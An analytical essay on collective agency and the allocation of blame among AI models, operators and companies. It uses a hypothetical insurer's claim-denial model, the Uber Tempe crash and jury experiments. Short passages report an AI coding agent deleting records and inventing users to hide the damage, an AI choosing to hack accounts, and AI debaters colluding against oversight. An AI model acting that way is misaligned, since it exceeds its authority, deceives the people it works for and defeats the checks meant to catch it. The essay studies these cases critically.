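The objection is strongest against treating every cause as a part. A hospital's forms affect the insurer's denials, but the hospital is not part of the insurer. Clark and Chalmers avoid this error because their conditions exclude most causes, including the hospital. Adams and Aizawa would still object that even the closest connection to a thing doesn't show what that thing does. This objection is weaker for a language model than for a pencil, since the model compares the claim with the policy. But the comparison might make the model a second thinker rather than part of the clerk's thinking. An assessor can decline to count the hurried clerk as a separate check on the model without settling whether the two share a mind.

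The case of Otto is about what belongs to a person who already has goals, such as seeing the museum, so it also does not show when a team has goals of its own. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which Clark and Chalmers cite for its work on how groups think, studies a whole team. Hutchins observed navigation on US Navy ships, where some sailors take the bearings of landmarks, another writes them down, and another draws them as lines on a chart that cross at the ship's position. Nobody does the whole calculation, so explaining it requires studying the sailors, their instruments and the chart together.

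The same is true of the insurer. The search tool finds the earlier files, the model compares the claim with the policy, and the clerk decides, so explaining a denial means looking at all three. But a group can work something out together without having a goal of its own, as a crew can work out a ship's position even if only the captain cares where the ship is.

### Groups with attitudes of their own

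Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is about when an organised group becomes an agent. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes their definition of an agent, which also applies to people and machines. An agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how it requires things to be. It can process both kinds of state and act when the world does not match its requirements. List and Pettit's own example is a simple robot, so a system does not have to be sophisticated to count as an agent.

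A group can meet this definition and still hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose the insurer's appeals office has a panel of three, and a claim is valid only if the policy covers the treatment and the claimant filed on time.

| Panel member | Treatment covered? | Filed on time? | Pay the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
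| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two questions and follows the answers, it pays a claim that two of its three members would refuse. If it votes directly on payment, it refuses the claim even though, for each condition, a majority thinks the claim meets it. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. A panel that wants consistent views needs a procedure for forming them, and its view may then differ from what most members think.

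*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises Peter French's argument that companies are agents because their organisational charts and decision-making rules turn the acts of many employees into a decision of the corporation. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, and that a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind. List disagrees, arguing that firms, courts and states really are agents when suitably organised, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what they do.

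List extended this view to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). According to Fourie, List thinks agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". An AI system, like a company, can therefore be an agent without having a human mind.

The insurer as a whole probably counts as one agent. It has records of its claims and costs, and its managers have adopted a budget and change the quota when spending exceeds it. The case for counting the clerk and the model together as one agent is weaker. The clerk is trying to meet the quota, while the model was trained to match past decisions. When they disagree, the clerk's decision stands, and no procedure combines their views into a joint one. The appeals office has a procedure, a purpose and the power to reverse denials, so it may well be an agent within the insurer.

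The model may also be an agent on its own. Dai suggests how a language model could fit the definition. Its weights and activations would represent the world, its instructions and fine-tuning would supply its motives, and it would act by producing text. Dai doubts that we can learn much about ethics from this. If a simple robot and an ordinary language model both qualify, then calling the insurer's model an agent does not mean it is likely to cause trouble.

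### Adapting to consequences

List and Velasquez disagree about what a company really is, and an assessor could not resolve that by counting denials. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers an experimental test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not move if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent.

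Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and by choosing left, 30%. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and let the mouse learn this, it will switch to going left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

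To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenters can make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If changes to the ice then stop affecting the mouse's choice, the mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

This test excludes some things that people often call agents. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would work as before. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, when a system learns by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained system, whose rules no longer change.

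Suppose the regulator starts fining the insurer for every wrongful denial. The model's weights are fixed, so it keeps making the same recommendations. The managers could retrain it, so the model and its training process together might pass the test. If the insurer uses a language model, the managers could also mention the fine in its instructions, and it might then recommend fewer denials. The assessor would have to decide whether the model had adapted or had only applied a fixed rule to new information.

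The method has trouble distinguishing partners who share a goal. In one example, a robot helps a person but has to learn what she wants from her actions. The method attributes all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and leave the correction to later work.

### Replacing several agents with one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds on this work to define when a group counts as one agent. The test is whether treating the group as a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts its behaviour, not whether the group has a mind.

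They start with a *causal game*, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each item has a *mechanism*, the rule for how it depends on the others. A decision's mechanism is the decider's policy, such as "confirm every denial that looks normal". An experimenter can change one mechanism and see whether the others change in response.

The next step is to say what it means to pursue a goal. A *utility function* U gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy is a *best response* if no other policy would have a higher expected utility while everything else stayed the same. For a policy s and a context c, which describes all the other mechanisms, the condition is

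s ∈ arg max E[U | s′, c], taken over every available policy s′

Something counts as an agent with the goal U if its policy is a best response in every context.

By itself, this definition makes everything an agent. If U assigns the same number, say 7, to every outcome, then any policy is a best response, and even a rock counts as an agent that is indifferent between outcomes. As Jørgensen and colleagues note, this description makes no false predictions only because it makes no predictions. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts, which excludes the rock. Something that reacts haphazardly can still qualify, since any reaction is a best response when utility is constant. An assessor therefore also needs to name a goal that rules out some of the things the group could do.

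The last step is to compare the detailed model of the group with a simpler one that contains a single agent. Each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed model, and some details may drop out altogether. The analyst needs one rule, τ, for translating outcomes into the simple model's terms and another, ω, for translating changes to the mechanisms. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if

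P(τ(V) after change y in the detailed model) = P(V* after change ω(y) in the simple model)

Here V and V* are the variables of the two models. The probabilities must be the same whether the analyst changes the detailed model and translates the result, or translates the change and makes it in the simple model. This must hold for every change that ω can translate, and also when the analyst changes nothing. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change in the simple model corresponds to a change in the detailed one.

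A shared goal is not enough for a group to pass the test, because the result also depends on how its members reason. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents receive 1 each if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The insurer's clerks and appeals office could be in this position if they had to use the same filing system and the new one was better. A single agent would always choose the new system for both. Two departments that each respond to the other could keep the old one indefinitely, because neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model predicts one result where two are possible, so it is not valid. But if each department assumed the other would follow its choice, both would choose the new system and they would count as one agent.

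The paper also proves a limit on when a strong abstraction can represent several parts of a group as one non-trivial agent. The combined decision-maker is not a non-trivial agent if each part follows a fixed rule whatever happens elsewhere and the simple model keeps all the distinctions in the information the parts receive. A fixed model and a program that automatically carries out its recommendations therefore could not together form such an agent, however much harm they did. The proposition does not apply once a clerk who reacts to the quota joins them, but that does not prove the enlarged group is an agent.

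The condition about information is easy to overlook. Suppose the insurer's model wrongly denies 2% of valid claims that come with a hospital letter and 22% of those without one. If one valid claim in ten lacks a letter, the model denies 4% of valid claims overall. If hospitals get slower and three in ten lack a letter, it denies 8%. An assessor whose simple model of the insurer includes only whether claims are valid would think the insurer had become harsher, although the rule for deciding claims had not changed.

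### An actor and a critic

Many AI systems learn using two parts. The *critic* forecasts how much reward each action will bring, and the *actor* uses the forecasts to choose an action. Reward is the score the designers want the system to obtain. The critic's utility depends only on accuracy and equals −(r − y)², where r is the actual reward and y is the forecast for the chosen action. The actor's utility is the forecast y.

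Neither part maximises the true reward. A critic gets a perfect score for correctly forecasting no reward at all, and an actor gets a high score for choosing an action with a high forecast even if the forecast is wrong. Together, however, they do maximise it. Suppose there are two actions, and let s be the probability that an action leads to a good state. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad one. The expected reward is then

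0.9s + 0.2(1 − s)

If the probability s is 0.3 for the first action and 0.8 for the second, the expected rewards are 0.41 and 0.76. These are also the critic's best forecasts, because forecasting the true average minimises the average squared error. The actor chooses the second action. If someone swaps the two probabilities and the critic relearns its forecasts, the actor chooses the first. A single agent whose only goal was the reward would make the same choices.

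Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a one-agent diagram describes this two-part system accurately but in less detail. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this by showing that the diagram is a strong abstraction of the system and that its single agent makes a best response to the reward. The one-agent diagram omits the critic, although the pair could not pursue the reward without it.

The result matters for safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues consider an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. A standard method for reading incentives off the analyst's diagram would indicate that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, even though in practice it is trying to influence both.

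An insurer could build a pair like this without intending to. Suppose one program forecasts the cost of paying or denying each claim, and another chooses the cheaper option. Paying a valid claim costs $1,000. Every appeal succeeds and costs a further $200 to handle. Denying a valid claim therefore costs $60 on average if the claimant has a 5% chance of appealing, and $1,080 if the chance is 90%. The pair denies the first claim and pays the second. An auditor who examined the programs separately would find that one makes accurate forecasts and the other follows them, but together they save money by refusing people who seldom appeal. If the regulator fined the insurer $1,000 for each wrongful denial and the forecasts included the fine, the pair would pay both claims, as a single agent trying to save money would.

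### Measuring how closely a group behaves like one agent

Few real groups will fit a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well it fits some simulated countries. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in all vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world's total, and a, b and d are numbers that vary between citizens. Each citizen gains from the country's own pollution up to a point and loses from the world's total.

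The researchers then reduced *a* for some citizens by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as a single agent with a utility of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences change the country's, and tested it on 500 more. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts that pollution will stay the same. The table gives the average errors, summed over the five countries.

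| Voting method | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, citizens report their preferences, payments remove any reason to lie, and the country chooses whatever gives its citizens the highest total utility. The country then has one utility function, the sum of its citizens', so the one-agent model's small error must come from the network's estimates. Median voting doesn't guarantee a single utility function, but the model still predicts the country's behavior well. When each country lets a randomly chosen citizen decide, the model does worse than assuming that nothing changes.

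The same people can therefore behave like one agent under one procedure and not under another. For the insurer, this suggests looking at how it turns the views of its managers and clerks into decisions, as well as what those people want. However, the simulation is deliberately unrealistic, and its results apply only to these made-up countries. The failure in the last row also has a simple explanation, since nobody can predict which citizen the lottery will pick. A different utility function might have fitted the countries better, so a poor result does not prove that no one-agent model would work.

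### Is the insurer trying to deny people who seldom appeal?

The insurer retrained its model each year on decisions nobody had overturned, and ended up turning away the people least able to appeal. An outsider could easily conclude that the company was trying to save money at their expense. An assessor can test that conclusion by changing the consequences of a denial, leaving the managers outside the boundary at first.

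Suppose a charity gives claimants free help with their appeals, and people who used to accept denials begin to contest them. An agent trying to save money would start paying more of these claimants. Retraining would have the same effect, because the appeals office would reverse their denials, the reversed denials would drop out of the training examples, and the next model would recommend fewer denials like them. An increase in payments therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right.

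A fine for uncontested wrongful denials would be more revealing. An agent trying to save money would deny fewer valid claims, but the retraining process would continue as before because uncontested denials would still enter the examples as correct. The money-saving explanation would therefore lead to a false prediction.

The assessor could propose another goal that fits both results, such as denying every claim that nobody will contest. To test this, the company could restart the process with a model that makes no wrongful denials. An agent with this goal would soon start denying people who seldom appeal. Retraining alone would have no wrongful denials to copy, so it would not start denying them unless the clerks or the next model made new errors. The company would have to run this test in a simulation or wait several years. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that their models describe where a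 system settles, not how it learns.

If the process fails these trials, it is unintentionally harming people who seldom appeal. Auditors could then break the cycle by checking a sample of uncontested denials and correcting any errors before the next retraining. But if the insurer were an agent trying to save money, its managers might respond to the audit by finding another way to pay less, such as a longer form. The insurer may well be such an agent once the assessor includes the managers, since they would notice a fine and could change how the model is trained. The verdict on the insurer's goal depends on whether the managers are inside the boundary.

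### How the verdicts compare

These are the likely verdicts on the insurer's parts:

| What the assessor examines | Close coupling | Group agency | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | At most a part of the clerk's thinking | An agent on a generous reading | Not a non-trivial agent while its policy is fixed |
| Careful clerk and model | Two systems | No attitudes as a pair | One agent, the clerk, using a tool |
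| Hurried clerk and model | Nearly one system | No attitudes as a pair | One agent, the clerk, using a tool |
| Appeals office | Separate from the clerk and model | Probably an agent | An agent if correcting errors predicts its decisions |
| Whole insurer, with managers | Not one system | Probably an agent | An agent if one goal predicts how it reacts to changes |

The tests' results differ most for the hurried clerk. The clerk and the model are nearly one system under the close coupling test because the clerk accepts what the model recommends. Under the prediction test, only the clerk adapts, since a change in the managers' quota would change how the clerk works but not how the model does. Both results can be correct because close coupling concerns how the pair reaches a judgment, while the prediction test concerns whose goal explains the pair's behaviour.

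The appeals office is the easiest case, and its independence is worth protecting. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework to check safety methods that rely on AI systems opposing each other, such as debates between two models before a judge. A debate could fail if the debaters acted as one agent with some goal other than the truth. The insurer would run a similar risk if it gave appeals to a second AI system whose training rewarded it for keeping costs down, because the two systems could then pursue the same goal while appearing to check each other.

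### What an agency test cannot settle

An agency test cannot draw the boundary for the assessor, because the result depends on what the assessor measures. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the thing an agent values, their method will identify that thing's immediate causes as the goal. If the insurer wants to save money and the assessor records denials but not costs, the insurer will wrongly appear to value denials for their own sake. Fourie describes *enactivist* accounts, from philosophers who want a test without this weakness. These accounts ground agency in the organisation of living things and require a system to establish its own boundary rather than have an observer define it. Researchers who applied this standard concluded that current language models are not agents. The standard offers little help with the insurer, because people set the boundaries of its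 software and departments.

A group can also do harm without being an agent. The simulated countries under random dictators still polluted, although no national goal predicted how much. The insurer's retraining process would leave the same medical bills unpaid whether or not that was its goal. An assessor who finds no collective agent can drop the charge that the group had a bad goal, but not the charge that its outcomes broke the policy.

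Finding an agent also doesn't show whom to hold accountable. The forecasting program and the program that chooses the cheaper decision may pass the prediction test as a pair, but they have no money to pay a fine and cannot apologise to a claimant. The company can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Fourie explains that the law can treat it this way without deciding whether it is a moral agent. Dai goes further and argues that, in ethics, people should view AI as the result of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build. On that view, the most useful questions about the pair are who chose to minimise costs and whether anyone consulted the claimants.

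## How does the boundary move blame between models and operators?

After a wrongful denial, an assessor who examines only the last person to handle the file will blame the clerk who confirmed the model's bad recommendation, while one who examines only the software will blame the model. Both leave out the managers, who chose the model and set the quota.

### The person nearest the accident

A *moral crumple zone* is a human who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrowed the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who control it from further away.

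One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room staff thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, so the staff had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. A clogged pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish acknowledges that the staff made mistakes, but she objects that an account of those mistakes alone omits the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what the staff could see and do.

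Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The story also broke nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. The insurer's clerk is more exposed to blame than the technicians were, because the file was open on the screen and the click on "confirm" can be traced to the clerk.

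The person who absorbs the blame may be outside the system. In its records, Google attributed nearly all accidents involving its self-driving test cars to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. The insurer could similarly blame claimants for not appealing. Elish's cases show how such shifts happen but not how common they are, because she chose them as illustrations.

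### The machine as a separate culprit

An organisation can also draw the boundary around its software and present its own choices as a machine's misconduct. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Collard's *AI acts like an employee* (2026) reports that the airline called the chatbot a separate entity and denied liability for what it had told him. A tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held that the airline owed its customers a duty of care. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) records that Air Canada had to compensate the passenger.

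The airline had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and let it answer questions about fares. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, makes a similar point about AI agents in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. People give an agent its task, passwords and tools, and he thinks much of what looks like autonomy is the agent filling gaps in its instructions. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science she doubts a company can "simply say that the AI acted on its own and avoid responsibility".

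Treating software as a colleague may also weaken the checks on it. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues asked managers to review five business documents with planted errors in 20 minutes. All the managers saw the same documents, but each was told that they had been written by an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex, or an AI employee called Alex-3. Head Topics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese account of the experiment, reports no significant difference across the 813 managers in the analysis. But among managers whose companies already put AI on their organisation charts, the "AI employee" label reduced error detection by 17% compared with the "AI tool" label. These managers also asked for more checks by other people, which the researchers call the "hot potato" effect.

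This result comes from a small part of the sample. In the wider survey of 1,261 managers, 23% said their companies listed AI agents on such charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, only about 60 managers at such companies saw each label. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) quotes one manager on an agent called Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The researchers reply that the people who deployed Kevin are responsible.

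### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Some philosophers think that blaming the people behind a machine can be unfair too. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we may hold someone responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it and can predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules as it is used, so neither its maker nor its operator can meet these conditions. When it does harm, there may be nobody we can justly blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

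But people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance of it. The insurer's managers can't predict which claims the model will get wrong, but they can measure that it recommends denying 4% of valid ones and that hurried clerks correct few of these errors. If they keep using it anyway, they are responsible for accepting that risk. However, if a software update introduced a kind of error that nobody had reason to expect, and the managers had tested the update properly, it could still be wrong to blame anyone.

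A claimant may still receive compensation in such a case. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two legal doctrines that bear on this. *Strict product liability* can make a company pay for harm from its product even if nobody proves negligence, and the EU applies it to AI products released from 9 December 2026. *Vicarious liability* makes an employer liable for an employee's fault. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant pay the whole award. If the boundary had excluded the employee, the employer's share would have stayed at 45%, below the threshold. Courts do not treat an AI system as an employee, but Nguyen and colleagues discuss the comparison as one argument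 for assigning the AI's share of fault to the company that deploys it.

The *problem of many hands* is different, because each person may have known exactly what they were doing. The difficulty is that so many people contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980, writing about government officials. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, with the Therac-25 as an example. Several programmers and executives contributed to the machine, and their number obscured the responsibility of key individuals.

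Thompson thought we could still judge each official's responsibility by asking what they contributed, what they knew and whether anyone forced them. At the insurer, this would mean asking who proposed the quota, who knew about the overturn rate, and who could have changed either. Some people may have contributed very little, but that doesn't reduce the responsibility of a manager who saw the figures and ignored them.

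The law also offers the victim a way around the problem. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can make any one defendant who is at fault pay all the compensation due. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another 98%. The victim can demand $99,000 from the defendant with 1% of the fault, which helps if the other has no money. The victim doesn't have to work out who can pay which share, but the rule may be hard on the defendant who pays.

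Companies often try to solve the problem by making one person responsible for an agent. Collard, who works for the security training company KnowBe4, wants every AI agent to have a supervisor or owner, but says this can't mean watching the agent closely as it works. If the supervisor can't change the agent's permissions or stop it, the company has only chosen in advance who will be its moral crumple zone, the person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

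Even a single person's approval can be hard to interpret. The main example in Huang's *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) is an investor who used a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records and invented 4,000 users to cover the damage. Huang argues that people approve a broad task, the agent chooses individual operations, and the harm comes from the whole sequence. A log may show that a person approved 47 steps without showing that they approved the result. An investigator who finds a name beside each step therefore still has to find out what that person understood the steps would do together.

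### A score that depends on the boundary

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern suggested a way to calculate responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). In their account, the degree of responsibility of a factor that helped to cause an outcome is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. An outcome depends on a factor if changing the factor alone would change the outcome. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

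Their example is an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner. For each of the 11 voters, k is therefore 5 and the score is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so each scores 1.

Suppose the insurer still uses an old rule filter that rejects certain treatment codes. For one valid claim, the filter and the model each recommend denial, and either would be enough to deny it. Leave the clerk out for now. The model's score depends on how the assessor treats the filter:

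| How the assessor treats the filter | Value of k | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0 | 1 |
| Includes it as something that could change | 1 | 1/2 |
| Treats it as unchangeable background | None possible | 0 |

If we leave out the filter, the denial seems to depend on the model alone, so no other change is needed and the score is 1. This is wrong for the real insurer, because the filter would have denied the claim even if the model had approved it.

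If the assessor includes the filter, changing the model alone would not change the denial. The denial would depend on the model if the filter were changed first. That is one other change, so k is 1 and the model's score is 1/2. The filter also scores 1/2, for the same reason.

If the assessor includes the filter but treats it as unchangeable, the claim is denied whatever the model recommends, so the model is not a cause and scores 0. That score is reasonable if, for example, a law requires the filter, but misleading if the managers could switch it off and never thought to. If the software team scored the model 0 by treating the filter as fixed, and the filter team scored the filter 0 by treating the model as fixed, nothing would be held responsible for the denial.

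If the boundary also includes the clerk, who handles every denial and can overrule both the model and the filter, the clerk scores 1, because changing the clerk's decision would be enough to get the claim paid. The model and filter keep their scores of 1/2. The clerk scores 1 even if the quota left no time to open the file. If relaxing the quota would have led the clerk to overturn this denial, the quota scores 1 as well. The scores are therefore not shares of a fixed total, and a score of 1/2 does not mean half the blame.

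A model's score can also fall without anyone behaving better. If the insurer had nine old filters that would each have denied the claim, the model would score only 1/10, but the claimant would be no better off.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It averages the degrees of responsibility the person would have in the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one. If a manager believed, when switching on the model, that there was a 60% chance the filter would deny such a claim anyway, the manager's degree of blame would be 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. A careless manager may have had no good reason for that belief, so anyone judging negligence should use the beliefs the manager ought to have had.

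### The death in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 shows how several bodies can judge one event with different boundaries. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent others.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, its design prevented emergency braking and relied on the driver to act. The driver, who had been looking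 down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

In this final account, the brake was disabled and the car's vision system also failed to recognise what it had detected. In the earlier story, investigators had cleared the vision system and blamed the brake. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

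The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It found that Uber's self-driving unit contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who crossed while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department, which did not oversee testing sufficiently.

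Marc Green, who writes about human vision and accidents, objects to this ranking. The car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, and he considers a loss of vigilance inevitable in those conditions. He thinks the term "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault in the driver's mind rather than in her circumstances. The NTSB's findings partly support him, since the agency described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency and said that Uber did not adequately recognise the risk. But it also said that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

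Chockler and Halpern's formula doesn't justify the ranking either. If the driver would have prevented the death by paying attention, her inattention scores 1. Elish reports that Volvo's brakes were expected to stop the car in time, and if that is right, the decision to disable them also scores 1. Calling one the probable cause and the other a contributing factor requires another reason, such as how close each was to the collision.

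The legal proceedings had narrower boundaries. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks, so no court ruled on its liability to them. In March 2019, the Yavapai County prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

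| Proceeding | What was inside the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | Driver, driving system, company, pedestrian and state | One probable cause and several contributing factors |
| Family's claim | Company and family | Settlement |
| Prosecutor's review of Uber | Company's possible crimes | No charges |
| Case against the driver | Driver's conduct | Guilty plea and probation |

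The NTSB could use the widest boundary partly because it does not assign fault or legal liability. It made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and federal regulators. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant broke the law, so it can convict a driver without deciding whether the company gave her a reasonable job.

Whether the driver became a moral crumple zone is debatable. She had more control than the term suggests, because she could have watched the road. However, her employer had designed a job in which people predictably stop watching, and she was the only one to receive a criminal sentence. Elish quotes the Tempe police chief, who suggested soon after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could face charges. Investigators had not yet found out what the software did.

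### How people divide blame in experiments

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) tested whether people blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was steering correctly, but the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver made the mistake and the second driver did not intervene.

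Participants blamed people and machines about equally when only one driver was at fault, but they blamed the machine less when both were. Awad and colleagues estimated the difference at about 17 points in their first study (786 participants) and 13 in their second (382 participants). For the same actions, a machine acting as the main driver received an average rating of 68 if the second driver was also a machine, but 57 if the second driver was a person.

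People rated both kinds of driver as equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain why they blamed the machine less. The blame ratings for the machine covered both the car and its manufacturer, so putting a person in the car reduced blame for the company too. The insurer's clerk is like the second driver who fails to intervene, and these results suggest that the public would blame the clerk more than the software. But the effect disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

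The results look different when an AI agent has more freedom. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user only asks the AI to make money, and it decides to hack the accounts. Participants rated the blame for each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less. These are some of the average ratings:

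| What participants read | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Same request, with the AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 and 79 |

In the last row, the AI is split into a language model that plans the hacking and an agentic tool that carries it out. The user gives the same innocent instruction as in the row above, yet the user's blame falls by 22 points. Dividing the AI therefore changed how much blame went to the user, who is not part of it.

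Carro and Lagnado found a similar result when they added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. Participants blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They also saw the developer as a major cause, even though the developer was far removed from the hacking. This counts against the idea that ordinary people see nobody to hold responsible once an AI acts independently. It does not refute Matthias, who asked whom we may justly blame.

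People also judged the same act differently depending on who performed it. A person who hacked accounts because an AI had told them to received 87 points of blame, while an AI that did so on a person's orders received 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because people expect a human to be freer to refuse. All the participants came from Britain or the United States. They read invented stories that stated plainly what each party had done, which real investigators seldom know at the start.

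Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to an AI's share of the blame when the AI cannot legally be at fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two stories about harm from generative AI. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

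In the first round, 69 of the 190 jurors who passed a check on both stories gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. One gave it 65% for deleting a company's data and assigned nothing to the deployer, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Three other jurors began with identical answers about a leaked manuscript, but reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
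|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
| The remaining juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

One juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another increased everyone's share in proportion, as American law commonly does when a defendant cannot pay. The third reduced the deployer's share and moved the fault to the victim and the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, compensation would be $90,000, $88,000 and $75,000, respectively. In a state that bars compensation to any victim who is even partly at fault, the victim would get nothing in all three cases.

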